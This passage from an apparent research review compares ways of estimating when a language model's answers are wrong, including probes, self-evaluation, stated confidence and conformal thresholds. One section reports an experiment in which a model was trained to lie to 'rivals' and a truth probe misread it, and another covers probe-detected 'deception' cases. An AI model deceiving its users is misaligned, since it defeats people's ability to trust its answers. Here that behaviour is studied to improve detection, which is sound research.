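Obeso and colleagues found a similar gap on trivia and a larger one on long responses. They tested Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on an even mix of correct and hallucinated content. From the long responses, they used only sentences whose names, dates and other entities were either all supported or all fabricated.

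The yes-or-no question gave AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.89 on TriviaQA, well above chance, but the LoRA probes reached 0.97 and 0.98 on the same dataset. On long responses, the AUROCs for self-evaluation fell to between 0.58 and 0.68, while the LoRA probes reached 0.89 and 0.90 on LongFact. The LongFact figures are for single entities, so the two sets are not strictly comparable, but a difference in units is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 0.2.

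Prompt design does not seem to be the main cause either. Obeso and colleagues tried many prompts and found that asking within the original conversation worked best, since the context shows what a pronoun or figure in the sentence refers to. Asking about whole sentences worked much better than asking about single entities. Self-evaluation was substantially better in the larger model than in the smaller one, so it may improve with scale.

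### When a second look helps

Self-evaluation does better in some of Phalod's tests. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, and from a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Phalod calculated how likely the model was to write each option and took the most likely one as its answer. One version of this calculation adds up the log-probabilities of the option's tokens. The other divides that sum by the number of tokens, so that long options are not at a disadvantage.

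Phalod then asked each model to verify the answer chosen by the length-adjusted probability. For Qwen2.5 7B on ARC-Challenge, P(True) from this check had an AUROC of 0.886, compared with 0.555 for the length-adjusted probability. At 80% coverage, the error rate was 27.1% with P(True) and 36.9% with the length-adjusted probability. At 50% coverage, the rates were 12.1% and 36.2%. With errors limited to 10%, the system could answer 46% of questions using P(True) but only 1% using the length-adjusted probability.

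An AUROC of 0.555 is easy to beat, though. The plain sum is a stronger baseline and needs no second pass. The table gives the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) for all five models, where lower is better. Ranking the answers at random would give an AURC roughly equal to the error rate with no filter, which here is the error rate of the length-adjusted answers.

| Questions | Model | Error rate, no filter | Length-adjusted | P(True) | Plain sum |
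|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Phi-2 | 0.466 | 0.427 | 0.275 | 0.233 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.508 | 0.472 | 0.298 | 0.273 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.398 | 0.364 | 0.143 | 0.154 |
| ARC-Challenge | TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.721 | 0.731 | 0.700 | 0.714 |
| ARC-Challenge | DeepSeek-R1 Distill 8B | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.751 | 0.724 |
| TruthfulQA | Phi-2 | 0.532 | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.410 |
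| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.561 | 0.488 | 0.543 | 0.508 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.471 | 0.416 | 0.371 | 0.266 |
| TruthfulQA | TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.735 | 0.691 | 0.807 | 0.782 |
| TruthfulQA | DeepSeek-R1 Distill 8B | 0.599 | 0.514 | 0.605 | 0.581 |

The plain sum beat P(True) in eight of the ten cases. The sum often chooses a different answer, so its lead does not always reflect better ranking. For Phi-2 on ARC-Challenge, the sum had a lower AUROC than P(True) (0.693 against 0.759) but a better AURC, which suggests that its answers were more often right. P(True) might do better if it verified the sum's answers, but Phalod's comparison did not test this.

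On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, verification made the filter worse for three of the five models. TinyLlama's AUROC fell from 0.562 to 0.363, so the model tended to give wrong answers a higher P(True) than right ones. Phalod suggests that a model may detect weak reasoning but miss fluently written false statements, but notes that the two datasets differ in too many ways to establish this.

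DeepSeek-R1 Distill is a reasoning model, but it had no chance to reason in this test because its answer and its verdict both came directly from token probabilities. It got only 28% of the ARC questions right, about the same as guessing among four options. Its poor results are therefore weak evidence of how well a reasoning model can check itself under normal conditions.

### Reasoning before stating a number

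In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) tested how much reasoning helps. They gave 270 questions on facts and mathematics to a larger distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 (32 billion parameters) and varied how many tokens it wrote before giving its answer and confidence. If it stopped too early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

Without reasoning, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.56, little better than chance. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, it rose to 0.80. Accuracy also rose from 41% to 63%, so the two AUROCs were measured on different sets of answers. The comparison is cleaner on the 126 factual questions, where reasoning hardly changed accuracy. On these questions, about 200 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84. Semantic entropy from ten sampled answers reached 0.89 with a similar number of tokens.

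Even with longer reasoning, the model's stated confidence remained too high, averaging about 80% for wrong answers and 95% for right ones. A threshold of 50% would therefore let through many of the wrong answers, and a useful threshold would have to be above 80%.

These results mean that comparing a probe with a confidence score the model states without reasoning may underrate self-evaluation. This objection does not apply to Xi and colleagues' results, since both of their models reasoned before answering and Qwen's prompt included an instruction to think about its confidence.

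### Announcing the stakes

A model can also evaluate itself by deciding whether to answer, which need not involve a score. I-CALM, a method by Zong and colleagues, prompts the model to state its confidence, specifies the payoff for each outcome, and adds a short list of principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." In the main experiment, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and "I don't know" earned 0.4. If the model is right with probability p, answering has an expected payoff of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which exceeds 0.4 when p is above 0.7.

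Zong and colleagues used PopQA questions to compare I-CALM with an ordinary threshold on stated confidence, set to give the same coverage. The table gives each method's precision.

| Model | Coverage | Threshold on stated confidence | I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 67.7% | 64.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 67.0% | 67.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 42.9% | 48.5% |

I-CALM did clearly better for Llama, clearly worse for GPT-5 mini and about the same for Gemini. Zong and colleagues report an average improvement of 28.7% in abstention quality, on which random abstention scores 0 and perfect abstention scores 1. The three models' changes were −8%, +16% and +78%, so most of the average improvement comes from Llama's 78%.

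Removing any part of the prompt changed GPT-5 mini's results. Without the payoffs, coverage rose from 56% to 76% and precision fell from 64% to 57%. Without the stated confidence, precision rose to 74% but coverage fell to 25%, and the model withheld many correct answers. Without the principles, coverage rose to 68% and precision fell to 58%.

Models do not follow the payoffs exactly, however. In a separate test with GPT-5 mini, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100. A player maximising points would then answer only when more than 99.4% sure, but the model kept withholding about 47% to 48% of its wrong answers. When they raised the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40, the model withheld 78% of its wrong answers. It still showed 68% of its correct answers, although abstaining now earned 40 times as much as being right. In the penalty experiment described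 earlier, Kalai and colleagues also found that models answered too often for the stated stakes.

The operator of an I-CALM system therefore has to find a suitable payoff by trial and error. Changing the coverage also means running the questions again, whereas a system that stores a score for each answer only needs a new threshold. Zong and colleagues did not compare I-CALM with a probe, which for GPT-5 mini and Gemini would have required access to the models' hidden states.

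### Few distinct values

When a model states its confidence as a whole number from 1 to 100, in practice it uses very few of those numbers. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) found that Qwen3 32B used only eight different values on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to classify as positive or negative. It gave a confidence of exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. They saw the same pattern on three other datasets and with a second model.

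Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers have a stated confidence above 95%, 550 have exactly 95% and 350 have less. The operator can show 10% of the answers with a threshold just above 95%, or 65% with a threshold of 95%, but nothing in between. If the 550 tied answers contain too many errors, the operator has to accept them all or drop to a coverage of 10%. Ties at zero limit the choice of threshold for semantic entropy in the same way.

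Ties can also distort the evaluation. A straight line between the points at 10% and 65% includes coverages that no threshold can produce, which a stepped line avoids. When Merdjanovska and colleagues switched between the two kinds of line, one method based on the consistency of sampled answers went from the best of those they compared to the worst. They recommend the stepped line.

If token probabilities are available, averaging the confidence numbers the model might write, weighted by their probabilities, can break ties. For example, if the model gives 95 a probability of 0.6, 90 a probability of 0.3 and 60 a probability of 0.1, it will most likely write 95, but the weighted average is 57 + 27 + 6 = 90. Another answer for which the model also writes 95 will usually have a different average. With this change, stated confidence had the best area under the accuracy–rejection curve, a metric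 closely related to AURC, of all the methods tested. It improved on plain stated confidence by 2.3 points without extra inference compute. A probe's scores are already continuous, so exact ties are rare.

### How much the prompt matters

The wording of a verification prompt can change whether the method appears to work. Phalod also tried a prompt that described the task as an audit. On ARC-Challenge, the two prompts' AUROCs differed by at most 0.03 for every model. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC for Qwen2.5 1.5B was 0.620 with the audit prompt and 0.548 with the default one. The length-adjusted probability scored 0.611, so verification looked slightly better than that measure with the audit prompt but worse with the default.

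Comparisons with other scores are just as fragile. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), Kim and Kang compared stated confidence with the average probability of the answer's tokens for five open models on four datasets. They kept the answers, stated confidence and grades fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they calculated its token probabilities.

Asking the model to state its confidence gave a mean AUROC of 0.702. Token probability reached only 0.568 when the answer followed a bare question, but 0.757 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the prompt reversed which method scored higher, and the confidence intervals supported the reversal. Most of the effect came from the instruction in the prompt rather than the exact position of the answer.

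This may help explain why earlier studies disagree. Kim and Kang cite Tian and colleagues (2023), who found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, and Ni and colleagues (2024), who found token probabilities better for less common questions. A hidden state also depends on the preceding text, so a probe trained with one prompt may not work equally well with another.

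### Why the two scores disagree

One explanation is that a stated confidence of 95% mainly indicates that the model will commit to its answer, rather than that the answer has a 95% chance of being right. According to Xi and colleagues, Kumaran (2026) found that stated confidence predicts whether a model will submit an answer or abstain much better than it predicts whether the answer is correct, even in reasoning models. Xi and colleagues also cite Ji and colleagues (2025), who found that the uncertainty in a model's wording follows a single direction in its hidden states, and that this direction is only loosely related to semantic entropy.

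Kim and Kang found further evidence by giving models answers to rate. Stated confidence barely separated the correct answer from a plausible wrong one taken from another model, and it changed when Kim and Kang wrote the same correct answer differently. It was also biased towards the model's own wrong answers. This bias is especially harmful in a filter, which has to catch those answers.

Podolak and Verma propose that a model's stated confidence summarises the alternatives it has written down while reasoning, and that it has no hidden confidence to report. To test this, they gave DeepSeek's chain of thought to a separate model, which predicted the final answer and a confidence level. The separate model's confidence was about as reliable as the confidence DeepSeek had stated.

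That result shows that the chain of thought is sufficient to explain the stated number, but the hidden states may still contain more information. Podolak and Verma did not train a probe to find out. Phillips and colleagues tested smaller models with probes that read the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, and reached AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.89 on TriviaQA. Part of that signal may be question difficulty, but difficulty also helps predict whether the answer will be right. It seems more likely that the information exists before the model reasons and that the model makes little use of it when asked for a number straight away.

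In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined individual cases where a model's own output probabilities disagreed with a linear probe on its last layer. They sorted the cases by how confident the output and the probe each were. They tested two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), science questions reduced to one right and one wrong option (SciQ), and factual statements to classify as true or false (CREAK).

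Liu and colleagues call a disagreement between the model and the probe confabulation when the model is confident and wrong while the probe is unsure. When both are confident but only the probe is right, they call it "deception", in quotation marks because they make no claim about intent. Heterogeneity means that each method is better on a different part of the data. Most disagreements were confabulation or heterogeneity, and only the CREAK dataset had a significant number of "deception" cases. Liu and colleagues conclude that the probe's advantage comes largely from better calibration on uncertain questions, rather than from a larger number of confident correct answers.

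A probe can still improve selective answering without identifying the right answer. A confabulation is a wrong answer that would pass a filter based on the model's own probability, but an unsure probe could hold it back. Better calibration improves a filter when it comes from giving different scores to answers that the model scores alike, but not when it comes from lowering every score while keeping the same order, as isotonic regression does.

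The two methods fail on different questions, so Liu and colleagues also tried a weighted average of the methods' probabilities, choosing the weight on 500 validation examples. The table shows each method's accuracy in choosing between two options.

| Questions | Model | Model's own probabilities | Probe | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | no gain |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
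| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | no gain |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The average beat the probe in four of six cases. The largest gain was for GPT-J on science questions, where the error rate fell from 11.4% to 9.5%. On CREAK, the models' own probabilities were close to chance, so they could add little to the average. Liu and colleagues used one prompt per dataset and expect that a better prompt would have changed the results, particularly on CREAK. They measured accuracy at full coverage and did not test whether the average improves filtering.

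### Is the comparison fair?

Unlike a prompt, a probe usually learns from graded examples and has access to the model's hidden states. Xi and colleagues trained their probe on about 10,000 graded answers, while the stated numbers came from a prompt with no training. The probe's lead could therefore come from its training rather than its access to hidden states.

Xi and colleagues partly checked this by training a classifier on the stated confidence, the response length, the number of hesitant phrases and the answer's token probability, but no hidden states. The table gives AUROCs for TriviaQA and the average AUROCs for the other three datasets.

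| Model | Questions | Stated confidence | Trained on surface features | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | TriviaQA | 0.825 | 0.858 | 0.948 |
| Qwen3 14B | Other three | 0.715 | 0.697 | 0.815 |
| Ministral 3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.669 | 0.770 | 0.919 |
| Ministral 3 8B | Other three | 0.636 | 0.673 | 0.782 |

On TriviaQA, training on these features closed 27% of the gap between stated confidence and the probe for Qwen and 40% for Ministral. On the other datasets, training closed a quarter of the gap for Ministral and made Qwen's ranking slightly worse. Part of the probe's advantage comes from graded examples, but most of it seems to depend on the hidden states.

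Another way to make the comparison fairer is to train the model itself on graded examples. Obeso and colleagues fine-tuned their Llama models to answer the yes-or-no question correctly, using labels from the same annotation procedure as the probe's. To their surprise, the fine-tuned models did only slightly better than models given the plain prompt. They add that training the model to reason before answering might have worked better.

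Liu and colleagues got a different result when they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on questions with their correct answers and compared its output with a probe on the original model. The fine-tuned model was more accurate by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, and the probe was more accurate by 1.7 on BoolQ. The two results do not contradict each other, because Liu and colleagues trained their model to answer the questions, whereas Obeso and colleagues trained theirs to find errors in finished text. But they do show that a probe that is more accurate than prompting a model without fine-tuning may lose that lead once the model is fine-tuned.

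No study has tested P(True) against a probe as carefully. Xi and colleagues left it out of their main comparison. Gekhman and colleagues, in the comparison described earlier, used P(True) without training and did not test the two scores as filters. A fairer test would also use the probe's graded training answers to improve P(True), for example by choosing the prompt or showing the model some worked examples.

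A linear probe adds almost no compute to each answer, but someone has to grade the training answers, and each new model needs its own probe. P(True) requires another pass through the model for every answer. A stated confidence score takes only a few extra tokens, or a few hundred if the model has to reason first, and it is the only one of these scores available from a service that returns only text.

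## How is the threshold set, and does it hold on new questions?

An operator can calculate the threshold from the benefit of a right answer and the harm of a wrong one, or tune it on graded questions to reach a target error rate. Either way, a threshold that works on one set of questions may fail on another.

### From costs to a threshold

The guessing rule from the first section also applies to a filter. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and abstaining earns 0, an answer is worth showing when its probability of being right, p, satisfies

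$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

Conversely, a threshold of t implies a penalty of t/(1 − t) for each wrong answer, so an operator who picks 0.8 treats a wrong answer as four times as bad as a right answer is good. Kalai and colleagues propose stating penalties as t/(1 − t) in test instructions. If abstaining scores r points instead of zero, the threshold becomes (c + r)/(1 + c), where c is the penalty for a wrong answer. For example, if c is 3 and passing a question to a human expert loses 0.2 points, r is −0.2 and the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.70.

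The cost rule is stricter than a seemingly equivalent target error rate because it judges each answer separately, while the target applies to the average. Suppose 100 answers are each right with probability 0.99 and another 100 with probability 0.85. At a cost of 9, the rule shows only the first group, because 0.85 is below the threshold of 0.90. A target of at most 10% errors allows both groups, because together they contain about 16 errors in 200 answers, or 8%.

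The rule needs a calibrated score. If stated confidence were as inflated as Qwen's on SimpleQA-Verified, the rule would show many wrong answers even with a high penalty for them. Without calibration, the operator can try each threshold on graded questions and keep the one that earns the most points. For the ten answers in the first section and a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the rule's threshold of 0.75 shows three right answers and one wrong one, for 0 points. A threshold of 0.85 shows only the three right answers, for 3 points. But ten answers are far too few to establish that 0.85 is better.

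### Tuning on held-out questions

To reach a target error rate α, the operator grades the model's answers to a calibration set of questions and picks the loosest threshold that keeps the error rate at or below α. The calibration questions must be separate from the ones used to train the probe. Phillips and colleagues tuned their filters this way and used a metric called target calibration error to measure how far the results missed the target.

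One reason for such misses is that error rates measured on small samples are unreliable. In the ten-answer example, a threshold of 0.85 lets through three answers, all of them right. Even if the true error rate were 63%, three answers would all be right 5% of the time. Larger samples can also mislead: if a threshold lets through 50 calibration answers and its true error rate is 15%, there is a 22% chance that at most five are wrong, which would make the threshold appear to meet a 10% target.

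Trying many thresholds increases this risk, because each one is another chance to pass by luck. With five independent thresholds like the one above, the chance that at least one passes would be 71%. Real thresholds show overlapping sets of answers, so the chance is lower, but still higher than for a single threshold.

### Replacing the estimate with a bound

Wang, Duan and colleagues, in *COIN*, a method presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, use an upper confidence bound instead of the observed error rate. For each threshold, they count the m calibration answers it would show and the w wrong ones among them. They then find the highest true error rate R that could plausibly have produced so few errors:

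$$R_{\text{upper}} = \max\bigl\{R : P\bigl(\text{Binomial}(m, R) \le w\bigr) \ge \delta\bigr\}$$

Wang and colleagues use the one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate among shown answers. They set δ, the accepted chance that the bound is too low, to 0.05 and look for the loosest threshold whose bound is at most α. The true error rate among shown answers is then at most α with at least 95% confidence.

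Suppose the target error rate is 10% and the model shows 100 calibration answers at a given threshold. If the true error rate were exactly 10%, the model would make five or fewer errors 5.8% of the time and four or fewer 2.4% of the time. The threshold therefore passes with four errors but not with five, so the observed error rate must be 4% or lower to support a guarantee of 10%. With 1,000 shown answers, an observed rate of about 8.4% would be low enough.

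If none of the m shown answers is wrong, the upper bound on the error rate is 1 − δ^(1/m). So even with no mistakes, certifying an error rate of at most 10% at δ = 0.05 takes at least 29 shown answers, 5% takes 59 and 1% takes 299.

The formal rule also requires every stricter threshold to pass, so that the operator can't try many thresholds and pick one that passed by luck. If no scores are tied, the rule taken literally would never allow any answers, because the strictest threshold shows only one answer and its bound is at least 95%. The operator therefore has to choose in advance a starting threshold that shows enough answers, then loosen it until it fails. Wang and colleagues describe taking the loosest threshold that passes in practice, which relies on the error rate rising fairly steadily as the threshold loosens.

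They tested the method on TriviaQA and the multiple-choice set CommonsenseQA, using five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used entropy scores, but the method can use any score, including a probe's. Average test error stayed below the target. For Qwen2.5 14B on TriviaQA with a target of 15%, the average error was 12.6% when half of the questions were used for calibration and 10.2% when only a tenth were. A smaller calibration set gives a looser bound, which makes the filter stricter.

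On CommonsenseQA with the same model and target, the method kept 85% of correct answers, compared with 49% for an earlier method, conformal alignment. At a target error rate of 19%, it kept all correct answers, and its error rate levelled off at about 16.5%. This is apparently the model's error rate without a filter, so the filter no longer had to withhold any answers to meet the target.

The guarantee assumes that calibration and test questions are independent draws from the same distribution. Wang and colleagues met this condition by splitting each dataset at random, so their results do not show what happens when users ask different kinds of questions.

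### How much coverage a strict target leaves

*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) shows how quickly coverage falls as the target tightens. The table gives averages over two models on CoQA (conversational questions) and MedMCQA (medical exam questions).

| Target error rate | CoQA, coverage | CoQA, correct answers kept | MedMCQA, coverage | MedMCQA, correct answers kept |
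|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.6% | 15.9% | 9.8% | 15.7% |
| 10% | 28.4% | 36.9% | 34.7% | 52.8% |
| 15% | 46.2% | 56.7% | 58.7% | 84.8% |
| 20% | 64.1% | 74.2% | 70.5% | 96.0% |
| 25% | 78.6% | 85.5% | 76.5% | 98.0% |

At a target of 5%, the system withheld about five in six correct answers on both CoQA and MedMCQA. It found no valid threshold in 16% of CoQA runs and 22% of MedMCQA runs.

A weaker guarantee needs fewer calibration questions. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) uses conformal risk control, which keeps the error rate below the target on average over possible calibration sets. It does not give 95% confidence that the error rate will be below the target for the operator's particular set. For a target error rate of α, the method needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration questions, or 19 for a target of 5%.

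### Harder questions

Suppose a threshold keeps 80% of a model's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. If the model is right on 60% of 1,000 questions, the threshold keeps 480 right answers and 80 wrong ones, for a precision of 86%. If the 1,000 questions are harder and the model is right on only 6.6%, close to Qwen's accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified, the same threshold keeps 53 right answers and 187 wrong ones, for a precision of 22%.

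The filter separates right from wrong exactly as well in both cases. With a as the model's accuracy, k as the share of right answers kept and f as the share of wrong answers kept,

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{a}{1-a} \times \frac{k}{f}$$

Here the filter keeps right answers at 4 times the rate it keeps wrong ones (k/f = 4), so it multiplies the odds of being right by 4, from 1.5 to 6 on the easier questions and from 0.07 to 0.28 on the harder ones. To reach a precision of 86% on the harder questions, k/f would have to be about 85, so a filter that kept 80% of the right answers would have to keep less than 1% of the wrong ones.

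If only the model's accuracy has changed, the operator can correct the probabilities by multiplying each score's odds by the model's new overall odds of being right, divided by its old odds. For example, a score of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1. If the model's overall odds fell from 1.5 to 0.07, multiplying by 0.07/1.5 gives about 0.42 to 1, a probability of 30%. The correction needs only an estimate of the model's accuracy on the new questions. It doesn't change the ranking, so it can't improve the risk–coverage curve, but it keeps the operator from treating these answers as 90% reliable.

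*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested such a change in difficulty using the likelihood of the model's answer as the score. A threshold tuned on easy questions gave Qwen an error rate of 23.3% on hard ones, against a target of 10%. A threshold tuned on hard questions was safe, but it withheld almost every answer to the easy ones too. These figures depend on using a different model's score to define which questions are hard. When Qwen's own score defined difficulty, the error rate on hard questions was zero because the filter automatically withheld all of them.

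In *Pause and Reflect*, two models had error rates several times the target when a threshold tuned on an easier dataset was applied to a harder one. A third model had similar accuracy on both datasets, and its error rate stayed close to the target when the threshold was moved in either direction. Retuning the threshold on 25 graded questions from the new dataset restored control of the error rate in every case, but the models then answered fewer questions.

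A threshold tuned on one dataset can still work on another. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) tuned thresholds for long factual responses on LongFact and applied them to FactScore, another benchmark of long responses. The error rates, averaged over models, roughly matched the targets.

### When the ranking changes

The correction for accuracy works only if the score still ranks right answers above wrong ones. Orgad and colleagues tested this by training probes on each of ten datasets and applying them to the other nine. Most probes did better than chance on the new datasets, which could suggest that tasks share a signal of truth.

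However, a score that needs no training usually did about as well as a probe trained on another dataset. This baseline was the lowest logit, or unnormalised log-probability, among the exact answer tokens. The probe rarely beat it, and the exceptions were mainly between tasks that need similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions or different tests of common sense. When training and test questions came from the same dataset, the probe for Mistral 7B clearly beat the baseline, with an AUROC higher by 0.10 on trivia, 0.39 on pronouns and 0.21 on mathematics.

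Even these results overstate how well the probes would work in practice. Orgad and colleagues chose the layer and token that worked best on the test dataset, which an operator without graded answers could not do. They also subtracted any AUROC below 0.5 from 1, so 0.3 became 0.7. This makes sense for testing whether the hidden states carry a signal, but a filter that used such a probe without reversing its scores would tend to keep wrong answers over right ones.

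### A probe that reads backwards

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how such a reversal can happen. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B on a simple game in which the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user then asks for it. The model was rewarded for telling the truth to an "ally" and lying to a "rival". A linear probe trained to read the true bit from conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, which means it ranked almost every pair of conversations with different bits in the wrong order.

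The true bit could still be read from the same hidden states, since a probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on them. The AUROC of 0.006 therefore does not show that the model had hidden or lost the truth. With allies, the true bit always matches the answer the game calls for, so a probe trained only on these conversations may learn to detect either one. With rivals, the two are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit has an AUROC of 0.994 for the answer the game calls for.

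Testing the probe on more ally conversations would not reveal the problem. In a version with Llama 3.1 8B, Jayabahu compared two probes that both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly. On the same set of rival conversations, one probe scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

The probe trained on both kinds of conversation had about twice as many examples and needed labels for conversations in which the model lied. It may also have been reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. Jayabahu partly addressed this in another version, where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. The probe trained on both kinds still reached 1.000 in later layers, while the ally-only probe fell to 0.374 at one layer. But the model lied in only about half of those rival conversations. The experiments show that a reversed probe is not enough evidence that the truth is missing, but they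 do not show that reversals are common in ordinary question answering.

### The model's own answers

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment with statements built from templates, such as the false statement "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". Their probe, a small neural network trained on five topics and tested on a sixth, classified 83% of statements correctly using a middle layer of Llama 2 7B. Many of the false statements were implausible, so the researchers built a harder set with false statements that the model rated about as likely as the true ones. A probe trained on the original statements classified 74% of the harder set correctly.

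They then used Llama's own answers, sampling ten for each of a set of TriviaQA questions and keeping only the questions for which about half of the answers were right. Probes trained on answers to questions from some quiz websites and tested on others averaged only 56% to 59% accuracy, depending on the layer. Guessing would give about 50%, and tuning the threshold did not help the probes.

This test was harder than ordinary filtering because every question had about as many wrong answers as right ones, so detecting easy questions did not help. It is closer to choosing among answers to the same question, where the probes described earlier also did much worse than on answers pooled across questions. The poor result therefore does not mean that a probe would fail on the usual mix of easy and hard questions.

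Tuning the threshold did help in another test by Servedio and colleagues, who trained a probe on template statements and tested it on 245 sentences written by an older model, OPT 6.7B. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.89 increased accuracy from 64% to 73%. The AUROC was 0.77, so the ranking was useful even though the original threshold was wrong. Tuning did not help on the TriviaQA answers, which suggests that the scores there barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

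### Other languages

Changing the language can affect both ranking and calibration. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a probe on a model's French answers and applied it to five other languages. The table gives results for Qwen3 8B on questions from Global-MMLU, a translated exam, asked without answer options. The second AUROC column gives values for a probe trained on the test language, which were calculated from the differences the paper reports.

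| Test language | Model's accuracy | AUROC, French probe | AUROC, own-language probe | ECE, French probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 27% | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Spanish | 26% | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| English | 40% | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Polish | 23% | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Russian | 22% | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Japanese | 22% | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.31 |

The French probe ranked answers much better than chance in every other language, with AUROCs 0.03 to 0.08 below those of probes trained on each language. Transfer varied more across languages on MKQA, a set of translated search questions. There the French probe reached 0.82 on Spanish, as high as on French, but only 0.64 on Japanese, where a probe trained on Japanese reached 0.87. The average likelihood of the answer's tokens, which needs no training, scored 0.81 on the Japanese answers.

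Calibration worsened more on Global-MMLU, where the ECE rose from 0.16 in French to 0.42 in Russian. Differences in the model's accuracy between languages, which Kyriakou and colleagues link to calibration, cannot fully explain this. Accuracy was only 5 points lower in Russian than in French, and Polish, Russian and Japanese had nearly the same accuracy but quite different ECEs. The scores must also have shifted, perhaps because the language of the text moves the hidden state along the probe's direction. Correcting for accuracy alone would leave most of this error, so the operator would need graded answers in Russian to fit a new calibration.

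### Later in a conversation

A user's reply can also make the same question a different test for the probe. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe on Qwen2.5 7B's first answers to trivia questions and left it unchanged for the rest of the conversation. The user then said the answer was wrong and proposed a plausible but incorrect alternative, and the model's accuracy fell from 59% to 44%. The table compares four scores before and after the user's message, with the probe tested on questions it was not trained on.

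| Score | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.848 | 0.649 | 0.118 | 0.260 |
| Likelihood of the answer | 0.852 | 0.630 | 0.230 | 0.411 |
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 | 0.220 | 0.203 |
| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 | 0.497 | 0.375 |

The probe's ranking and calibration became much worse, while P(True)'s changed very little. On first answers alone, the probe, the likelihood and P(True) were about equally good at ranking.

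Asking the question again also raised the probe's scores. When Qwen answered wrongly both times, the score rose by 0.32 on average, so a wrong answer that first scored 0.4 would typically pass a threshold of 0.5 the second time. Llama 3 8B showed a similar rise, but four other models did not show it reliably on questions outside the probe's training set. Tran suggests that the probe follows the answer the model keeps, whether or not it is true, but the evidence is correlational. Jayabahu's game has a similar ambiguity. If the answers a model gets right are also the ones it is most committed to, we can't tell from the grades alone which property the probe detects.

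### What new labels can repair

The operator can grade answers to the new kind of question to check whether the ranking has changed or only the calibration. If the AUROC is still high, the operator can keep the probe and move the threshold, or fit a new mapping from scores to probabilities. If the AUROC has fallen, the operator has to retrain the probe or use another score, because a new threshold or mapping would leave the answers in the same order.

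Unlabelled questions are less informative than labelled ones. If only the proportions of familiar question types have changed, the operator can give more weight to the calibration questions that resemble the new ones. But *Hallucination Risk Evaluation Framework for Question-Answering in Video-Language Models* (2026) points out that similar inputs do not prove that a ranking will transfer, and instead uses a small graded sample from the new data to decide whether to replace the original score.

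Checking the ranking takes more labels than moving a threshold. With 25 right and 25 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.06, so a fall to 0.75 would be hard to detect. On questions as hard as those in SimpleQA-Verified, 100 graded answers would include about seven right ones, so the standard error would be about 0.10.

Retraining a probe usually takes more labels than retuning a threshold. Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe on 1,000 to 2,000 questions, whereas 25 were enough to retune a threshold in *Pause and Reflect*.

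## Can the model be trained to withhold its own doubtful answers?

Users of a service that returns only text cannot run a probe, because they have no access to the model's hidden states. The model's stated confidence is a poor substitute. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) measured an AUROC of 0.55 for Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence on trivia questions and up to 0.84 for a linear probe, so the stated confidence reflects little of the information that a probe can read. Training might teach the model to write the probe's score as its own confidence, or to skip the score and write "I don't know".

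### Teaching the model to state the probe's score

Xi and colleagues call their method probe-guided self-distillation. The model supplies its own training text, and the probe supplies the confidence figures in it.

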